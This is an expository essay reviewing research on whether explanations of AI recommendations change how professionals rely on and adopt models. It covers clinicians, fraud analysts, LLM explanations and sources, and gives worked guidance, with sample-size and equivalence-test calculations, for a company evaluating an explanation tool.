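Many professionals still say they need explanations. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians interviewed called explanations essential, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. Several of the HIV clinicians said much the same, and Wu and colleagues report that participants felt unable to justify acting on a prediction without knowing where it came from. According to *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), child-welfare workers who use algorithms every day stress the need to explain them to one another and to policymakers.

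These statements matter even though explanations often fail to raise reliance in experiments. A doctor may have to justify a treatment to a patient, a colleague or a court, and "the computer recommended it" is a poor justification. But an explanation can help a doctor justify overruling the model just as well as following it, so this need is separate from whether explanations make people follow a model. One HIV clinician noticed that the mock-up listed a patient's drug use with the year 2022 and wondered how old the information was. If a prediction depended on a record like that, the explanation would give a clinician grounds to reject the prediction.

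People can also justify a decision without referring to the model's reasoning. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do. A doctor who starts treatment after a call from a Sepsis Watch nurse can point to the patient's symptoms and test results, without knowing how the model weighed them. This works when independent evidence is available by the time of the decision. It would work less well if the warning came hours before any symptoms, because the doctor would have little to point to except the model.

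Explanations may also affect adoption for reasons that have little to do with how much individuals rely on a tool. Haas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets stricter transparency requirements for high-risk systems, which often include medical ones. A hospital might therefore install a tool with explanations and reject one without them, even if its doctors would follow both equally closely.

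Some evidence suggests that explanations make professionals follow a model more. Haas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists diagnosed more accurately when heatmaps showed which parts of an image had influenced the model. But they also overruled the model's wrong outputs less often. In another study, clinicians rated an AI that recommended sepsis treatments as more useful when it came with reasons, although they weighed its suggestions against their own judgment instead of simply accepting or rejecting them.

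The need for explanations may also fade over time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when people first use a tool and less once they have seen it perform well. Six of the 14 participants indicated that they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. The conclusion fits what the clinicians who had used TREWS for months said about it. But none of the 14 reported having used an AI-driven tool of this kind, so they were predicting how their needs would change. The prototype's predictions were also correct in every case they saw, which made a weak explanation easy to overlook.

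### Stated reasons and actual causes

Interviews and observation are good ways to find obstacles that an experimenter would not think to include. A laboratory study of sepsis warnings would probably have shown the explanation to the physician and missed the fact that at Duke only the nurse sees the screen. Observation can also confirm that an obstacle affects real decisions. Lebovitz and colleagues watched breast radiologists dismiss the tool's marks after a quick look, so they did not have to rely on what people reported.

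It is much harder to learn from interviews how much each obstacle contributes. The breast radiologists were short of time and thought their tool added little. If it had regularly found cancers they had missed, they might have made time for it, as the lung radiologists did. The three departments also differed in the disease, the images and the tool, and three departments are too few to show which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore suggest time pressure, the tool's value and the quality of the other evidence as possible factors for future research to examine.

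People may also be wrong about their own reasons, or prefer to give respectable ones. "I don't have time" is easier to say to a researcher than "I don't want a computer to correct me". In the nurse-scheduling study, some staff's accounts of the effect of reasons did not match how the group behaved. The TREWS clinicians could be mistaken in the opposite direction when they say that understanding a warning would not change their decision.

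The radiology study also can't show whether explanations would have helped, because none of the three tools gave any. An explanation was already available for the bone-age tool, a map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced its estimate, but the hospital had not installed it. Showing the map for a random half of the cases would test whether it changed radiologists' final judgments. Randomly giving them extra time on half the cases with the map and half of those without would also show whether the map helps only when they have time to use it.

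## Whether more use is the right aim

The argument for explaining models so that people use them more relies on more use being better. Whether it is better depends on which recommendations people follow. For a yes-or-no recommendation, there are four possibilities.

| | Person follows the model | Person departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
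| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

### How less use can mean better decisions

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations about whether to restock a bag, and 80 are right. One planner follows them all. A second understands the model and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones. A third misunderstands it and rejects 5 of the wrong recommendations and 15 of the right ones.

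| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Rejects mostly wrong ones | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90 |
| Rejects mostly right ones | 65 | 15 | 80 | 70 |

If an explanation turned the first planner into the second, use would fall from 100 to 80 while correct decisions rose from 80 to 90. A company that counted only how often planners followed the model would call the explanation a failure. It also couldn't tell the planner who is right 90 times from the one who is right 70 times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent.

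The number of correct decisions in the example is:

correct decisions = 80 + wrong recommendations rejected − right recommendations rejected

Rejecting recommendations therefore helps only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong. This is hard when only a fifth of recommendations are wrong. A planner who rejected 20 at random would, on average, reject 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and make 68 correct decisions out of 100.

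The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they rarely are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore measures reliance by its effect on people's payoffs instead of by how often they accept recommendations. The formula also works only for yes-or-no decisions, because with more options a planner can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

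### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The table of four possibilities grades reliance by outcomes, which Fok and Weld (2023) object to in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same recommendation from the model. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the model counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model in cases where it can be expected to outperform that person.

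This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. If a sound forecast leads the planner to send fourteen handbags and a storm keeps customers at home, she has not made a mistake. But this approach requires an estimate of how well she and the model would each do on that kind of case, which a company may not have. Outcomes are easier to record, and over many decisions they show whether someone tends to reject good recommendations.

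Perfect reliance by the outcome standard, which means following the model exactly when it is right, doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10 percent of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they decide for themselves. Avery is 80 percent accurate alone, so with the model she is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent of the time. Blake is 50 percent accurate alone and reaches only 55 percent with the model.

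### Explanations that also make wrong answers convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people tell an AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, at 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

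Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers prepared.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, while people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 percent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

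This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right (less underreliance) but less accurate when it was wrong (more overreliance). On the book reviews, people who saw explanations were more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that showed evidence for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

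Explanations don't always persuade people. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 people predict either someone's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could spot some of its errors. Explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed the AI. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) had 559 people predict reoffending. Different explanations helped in different ways, but none made people's predictions more accurate, fairer and more reliable at once.

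### Explanations that let people check the answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got better results with mazes. People had to find the real exit among four. An AI suggested an exit and was right for 80 percent of the mazes. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

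In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the route saves. People can easily solve a small maze themselves, so the route saves them little work, but in a large maze it replaces a long search with a quick check.

Their other experiments fit this account. When the route appeared as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which is tedious to follow, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall was bright blue, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion. People also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. Overreliance therefore seems to depend partly on whether people decide that checking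 is worth the effort, much as the breast radiologists decided that their tool's marks weren't worth the time.

People could catch the AI's errors by checking whether the highlighted route went through a wall. They didn't need to know how the AI solved mazes or be able to predict its errors. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without improving people's understanding of the model.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's recommendation. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in eight. In three of those, the recommendation and the AI's confidence were enough to achieve this without an explanation. In the other five, explanations seem to have made the difference, and these are the only tasks of the 29 in which Fok and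 Weld judge that people could use the explanation to check the answer. However, they already knew the studies' results when they made those judgments.

If they are right, explanations can do little for a stock planner, because nothing on her screen on Monday can prove that a shop will sell fourteen bags by Saturday. An explanation could still reveal a flaw, such as a forecast that ignores a holiday. But a model can be right or wrong however plausible its reasons are, and the apartment experiments showed that people can miss a serious error even when they can read the formula.

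### Language models that argue for their answers

A language model's explanation of an answer usually gives reasons to believe the answer, which may have little to do with how the model produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such explanations with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

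| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot had answered incorrectly.

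The best version depends on how accurate the model is. In this experiment, people with sources alone gave the most correct answers, 52.6 percent on average, compared with 51.5 percent for people with both. Suppose the model were right 90 percent of the time and people reacted the same way. People with both would then be right 0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × 23.1 = 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for people with sources alone and 90 percent for someone who always copied the model.

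Sources help mainly if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open sources. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but those a language model supplies sometimes aren't.

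People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Only three questions had inconsistent explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. But the result fits Fok and Weld's argument, because readers can check for a contradiction without outside knowledge.

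In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants science and maths problems too hard for most of them to solve. With no explanation, people accepted 60.4 percent of the AI's right answers and 54.2 percent of its wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, those figures rose to 74.0 and 58.0 percent. With arguments for and against, people accepted 67.7 percent of right answers and only 46.9 percent of wrong ones.

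Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's judgment of both right and wrong answers. But their figures also show a smaller improvement on both for a summary of the model's reasoning (66.0 and 51.0 percent). Each group had 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, and differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, but for only 56.5 percent of the model's actual reasoning traces, the working it had written out before answering. A different language model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown how the first model reached its answer.

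Making people rely on a model less is easier than making them rely on it more selectively. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

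### Models that sometimes give no advice

A model can also give no recommendation when its advice is likely to be poor. Suppose the restocking model makes recommendations in only 80 of its 100 cases, and 68 of them are right. In the other 20 cases, it would have been right 12 times. A planner who follows the 80 recommendations and is right on 14 of the other 20 cases makes 82 correct decisions, compared with 80 if she had followed the model 20 more times.

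This works only if people still listen when the model does give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and saw "No advice available" for two decisions. The study compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

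Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly, acceptance was 38.2 percent with constant advice and 53.3 percent with selective advice. Among the others, it was 73.4 percent with constant advice and 68.1 percent with selective advice, but this fall was not significant. Selective advice may therefore suit confident professionals better than people who depend on the advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues think selective advice spares confident people the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against their own. These people did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

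The extra acceptance seems to have been useful. It was largest when people's first choice had been poor, and the confident group's final answers improved relative to everyone else's. But these analyses were exploratory. The AI's advice was also always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted more bad advice too. And the researchers chose the silent cases at random, whereas a real system would try to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong.

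### What organisations, users and regulators want

An organisation has good reason to want its staff to use a model more when the model outperforms them. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the AI alone would nearly always have done better. In one, people predicted incomes with 65 percent accuracy alone and 73 percent with help, while the AI reached 75 percent. The AI alone also did better than people in the apartment experiments. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people who had an AI's help were more accurate than the AI. A manager who sees figures like these could reasonably conclude that most of the recommendations staff reject are good.

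Fok and Weld accept part of this argument. When rules require a person to make a decision that the AI makes better, they think a persuasive explanation may help by bringing the person's performance closer to the AI's. But they doubt that someone who follows an AI blindly provides meaningful oversight. If the company keeps planners because they know things the model doesn't, such as that a shop is closed for repairs, persuading them to follow every recommendation removes the reason for keeping them.

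If the company required everyone to follow the restocking model, the third planner would go from 70 correct decisions to 80, and the second would drop from 90 to 80. Whether the company gains depends on how many planners of each kind it has, which it can learn only by recording what happens after planners reject a recommendation.

A user may care less about a model's average accuracy than about being able to reject its output when it is wrong about them. A regulator may want the same protection for people affected by a model's decisions. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns automated decisions with significant legal or financial effects. An explanation that helps someone contest such a decision serves its purpose even if it makes people use the model less.

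Being able to reject recommendations also protects the planner if the model gets worse. Suppose customers' tastes change and only 48 of the model's next 100 recommendations are right. The planner who follows every recommendation makes 48 correct decisions. If the planner who understands the model still rejects three-quarters of the wrong recommendations and one-sixteenth of the right ones, she makes 84, by accepting 45 right recommendations and rejecting 39 wrong ones. This is optimistic, because new kinds of error may be harder to recognise, but even a much less perceptive planner would notice more errors than one who had stopped checking.

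The person who rejects a model's recommendation often doesn't bear the consequences. When employment counsellors overruled a model because they disagreed with how it treated college education, a wrong rating could harm the jobseeker. Letting professionals overrule a model protects the people affected only if those professionals are good at spotting its mistakes.

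## How to evaluate an explanation tool

Suppose a vendor shows a fashion company that stock planners who use its explanation tool correctly predict the model's recommendation for nine shops out of ten, compared with six for planners without it. The tool has passed a comprehension test, but the company doesn't know whether planners will send shops quantities closer to those the model recommends, reject the recommendations they should, or open the tool after the first month.

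The test also changes how people treat the explanation. Someone who has to predict the model's output must study the explanation because they have little other information, but a planner with forty shops to finish can look at the recommended number and skip the explanation.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these two situations using nearly the same materials. Online workers saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 percent of the plates. For half the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates for which the AI had fat content data. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

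In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from the explanation and the true fat content. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
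| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The comprehension test did not show that one explanation would help people catch many more of the AI's mistakes. People's preferences in the real task were misleading, because most people preferred the ingredients explanation, which led them to accept more mistakes. Preferences in the prediction task favoured the better explanation, but a designer could not have known it was better without running the second experiment.

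Buçinca and colleagues suspect the difference comes from attention. People found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding, which matters when they have to work through every explanation but not when they can skip them. The experiments did not measure attention, and they differed in other ways, such as whether people knew the true fat content. Still, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

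In a third study, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, like most people in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skipped. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason for caution about the common practice of testing software by asking a few users to think aloud. *XALIGN* (2026), for example, evaluates a tool for explaining weather predictions with three experts, who each thought aloud in a single session. It describes the results as initial feedback, not as evidence of long-term use.

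### Fraud analysts with realistic work

Even a study with professionals can mislead if it simplifies their work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied three fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk, and the analysts decide about the uncertain ones. They first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six factors that most influenced the score. The factors came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees).

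The analysts judged 62 percent of payments correctly with the data alone, 51 percent with the score, and 57 to 60 percent with the score and an explanation. The explanations may have recovered some of the accuracy lost with the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, went back to the same retailer and three analysts with payments the analysts had not seen. They made the task more like the analysts' daily work and added some comparisons.

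| | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Meaningless explanations for comparison | None | Random factors and irrelevant ones |
| Payments in each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

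The change in the main measure matters because accuracy gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake that have very different costs. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. They assume that declining a legitimate $100 order costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back.

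| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Possible revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random factors | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. It hardly changed the revenue lost, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught no more fraud. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per payment. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss in the table, so a company that chose by accuracy could have picked the option that lost the most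 revenue.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed with real explanations. The share of decisions they were sure about was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone. Their confidence fell back when the explanations showed random or irrelevant factors, so they could evidently tell that those explanations were poor, but their decisions were about as good as with real ones.

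Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features of the study at once, so we can't tell which one mattered most. They also presented the conditions in sequence, so practice could have affected the results. They point out that SHAP came first among the explanations and the meaningless ones came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful factors. The study had three analysts, so we can learn little from it about fraud analysts in general. It didn't measure comprehension or adoption but, unlike most evaluations, it did measure what the retailer cared about.

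### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already proposed a way to sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use the tool do their real task or part of it, as the fraud analysts did.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. They are often lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit.
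- In a functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers compute some property of the explanation, such as how few factors it uses, and treat it as a measure of quality.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also saw a use for cheaper evaluations. They thought a computed measure made sense once experiments with people had shown that it was a good guide, and they listed how to choose simplified tasks as an open problem. They imagined a large table showing how well each explanation method worked for each real task, which researchers could use to learn what different tasks have in common. They warned that the table would be expensive to fill in, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

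A computed measure of an explanation's correctness may not even predict how well people understand the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify a curve, using a highlight that marked the part of the curve behind the decision. They were right 69 percent of the time when the highlight was in exactly the right place, 54 percent when it overlapped with the right place by 70 percent, and 53 percent when it overlapped by 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The last two highlights would differ widely on a measure of correctness, but people did only slightly better than guessing with either.

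Most research on explainable AI still doesn't test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent, mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract and had actually done it. The search must have missed some studies, but even ten times as many would be only 7 percent. Some of the 128 papers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

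Studies that involve people often measure the wrong thing for a company that wants to know whether explanations increase use. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviews 82 user studies and notes that most papers in the field concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) says that many user studies leave out basic details, such as what they measured or how familiar participants were with AI.

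*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge work on understanding models by the decisions it makes possible, and should compare it with simpler ways of getting the same result. For explanations aimed at users, it recommends measuring whether people decide better or faster, or rely on the model differently. It is a position paper and does not test a tool against this standard.

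Running cheap tests first can still save money. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) suggest training a program on exactly the information a user would see, including the explanation, and checking whether it can learn to make the right decision. If it can't, the explanation probably lacks useful information, and there is little point in testing it on busy professionals. People may fail where the program succeeds, so explanations that pass still need a test with real users.

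### What the tool is for

The company should first write down what the explanation is meant to change. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) recommend specifying the decision: the available actions, the unknown fact that matters, and the payoff for each combination of action and fact. For the stock planner, these are the quantities of handbags she could send, the number customers will want, and the resulting profit or loss. The company can then randomly assign who gets the explanation and calculate its value as the average payoff with it minus the average payoff without it.

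Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already had the model's inputs and its prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. An explanation can therefore help only because real people do not make full use of the information they have. Before building an explanation tool, the company can record planners' decisions without explanations and estimate how much better someone could do with the same information. If there is little room for improvement, no explanation will improve those decisions much.

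Guo and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiments on beer and book reviews and found that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgments had already captured. They conclude that checking for this would have predicted the disappointing results.

The purpose also determines which results count as success. If the company wants planners to stop following the model in holiday weeks, lower reliance in those weeks is a success. If it wants more planners to use the tool at all, it has to measure adoption.

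### Four separate measurements

To measure comprehension, the company should ask planners to predict the model's output for new shops, including some where the model makes a serious error. Because the test makes people study the explanation, the company should give the test after planners have made the decisions it wants to measure, or give it to only a random half of them. If the tested half then uses the tool differently from the other half, the test has affected use.

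**Felt understanding** should have its own question and be reported separately. In the experiment with highlighted curves, Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. A company rarely knows how correct its explanations are, so it can't tell when to believe the ratings.

Measuring reliance separately for right and wrong outputs can show whether planners have become more selective, which a single average would hide. A sales forecast is rarely exactly right, so the company has to define "right" in advance, for instance as a recommendation that would have earned more than the planner's first choice. Past cases with known sales are useful for this test because planners can face the model's real errors without affecting actual handbag shipments.

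The company can measure retention from the tool's logs, but the result depends heavily on how it defines retention. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts people as active if they have used it at least once in the past 28 days. Another Microsoft scheme calls people habitual users if they have used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Someone who opens the tool once a month would count as active but not as habitual.

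Young proposes five stages of adoption with thresholds that a program can compute from logs. He has tried them only on artificial data so far, so a company could use his definitions, but they are not yet a validated measure. He also recommends reporting results for groups and never for individuals, partly because people who feel watched may change how they use the tool.

Comparing retention between groups can also mislead. Suppose that without an explanation, 40 of 100 planners try the tool and 20 still use it six months later. With an explanation, 60 of 100 try it and 24 still use it. More planners still use the tool in the second group, but retention is 40 percent instead of 50. This is because the explanation attracted some people who were unlikely to keep using the tool. The fair comparison is the share of all planners in each group who still use the tool after six months, which is 20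 percent without the explanation and 24 percent with it.

### What to compare the explanation with

An evaluation needs to compare planners who get an explanation with planners who get only the model's recommendation. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, show how misleading an evaluation can be without this comparison. They had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs. Some also saw a model's guess, and some of those saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the guess.

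| What people saw besides the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a real heatmap | 8.0 |
| The guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| The guess, from an AI named Pat with a picture | 8.0 |

People who saw the real heatmap were two years more accurate than people working alone. Most of that improvement came from the model's guess, and the heatmap's apparent contribution was not statistically significant. People were just as accurate when the AI had a name and a picture.

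A second group should get plain information about performance, such as "Last year this model's forecasts were off by three bags on average, and planners' own forecasts by four." If this increases use as much as the explanation does, the company doesn't need to build an explanation tool. If the company can add another group, it is also worth testing a meaningless explanation. In a study of fake hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, real highlighting improved people's accuracy by ten percentage points and random highlighting by seven.

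The company can also tell half of the planners in each group, truthfully, that a respected colleague has tested the model and uses it. This separates the effect of explanations from that of peers, which varied together at Tapestry. The table gives invented figures for the share of planners still using the tool after six months.

| | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 46% |
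| Explanation | 42% | 54% |

The explanation adds 2 percentage points without the endorsement and 8 with it. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. A positive interaction could mean that people bother to read an explanation once someone they respect has vouched for the model. A negative interaction might mean that the endorsement substitutes for the explanation.

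The endorsement should be a fixed message, so that the colleague doesn't also teach planners how the model works. Planners who sit together will talk about the tool anyway, so the company should assign whole teams rather than individuals to a condition.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose 40 percent of planners would still use the tool after six months without an explanation, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 46 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and wants an 80 percent chance (the experiment's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

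n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) / (0.46 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,065

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The second bracket measures the chance variation in each group, and the last term is the difference the company wants to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many people.

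This assumes that each planner decides independently. If the company assigns teams of ten, it learns less from each additional planner, because teammates influence one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same team, it has to multiply the sample by:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

Each group therefore needs about 2,025 people, or just over 200 teams. Comparing an explanation with no explanation takes two groups, or about 4,050 people, and adding a third group with performance information brings the total to about 6,075.

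Crossing the explanation with an endorsement needn't increase these totals if the company only wants each one's average effect, since every planner counts towards both comparisons. Detecting an interaction of 6 points takes about four times the sample, or roughly 16,200 people for the four groups in the table above, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half of the people.

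Comprehension is far easier to test than adoption. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people in each condition to detect a medium-sized effect on how well people understood an explanation. This partly explains why there are so many more experiments on comprehension than on adoption.

Few companies have thousands of planners. A company with 40, assigned individually to two equal groups, could reliably detect only a very large change, roughly from 40 to 80 percent. It would do better to measure reliance, since each planner makes hundreds of decisions, or to run the experiment jointly with other companies. But a hundred decisions by one planner provide less information than one decision each by a hundred planners, and the calculation has to allow for this as it does for teams.

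### Showing that an increase is too small to matter

If the experiment finds no significant increase, the company needs an equivalence test, rather than an ordinary significance test, to conclude that the explanation doesn't raise adoption enough to be worth having. The company chooses the smallest effect it would care about, called the margin, and tests whether the data rule out an effect that large.

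The margin should come from the decision at stake. Suppose a retailer has 5,000 planners, each additional user is worth $100 a year, and the explanation tool costs $30,000 a year to run. The tool pays for itself if it adds 300 users, or 6 percent of the planners, so the margin is 6 percentage points. The retailer has to set the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that gave the answer it wanted.

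Now suppose 40 percent of planners without the explanation and 41 percent of those with it are still using the tool after six months. With 2,025 people per group, in teams of ten as above, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. (The interval is 90 percent because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level.) The whole interval is below 6, so the company can say there was no meaningful increase. It is also above −6, so the company can rule out a meaningful fall and call the two versions equivalent.

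With the same percentages and 100 individually assigned people in each group, the interval would run from about −10 to 12 points. The difference would again be non-significant, but the explanation could help a lot or do real harm.

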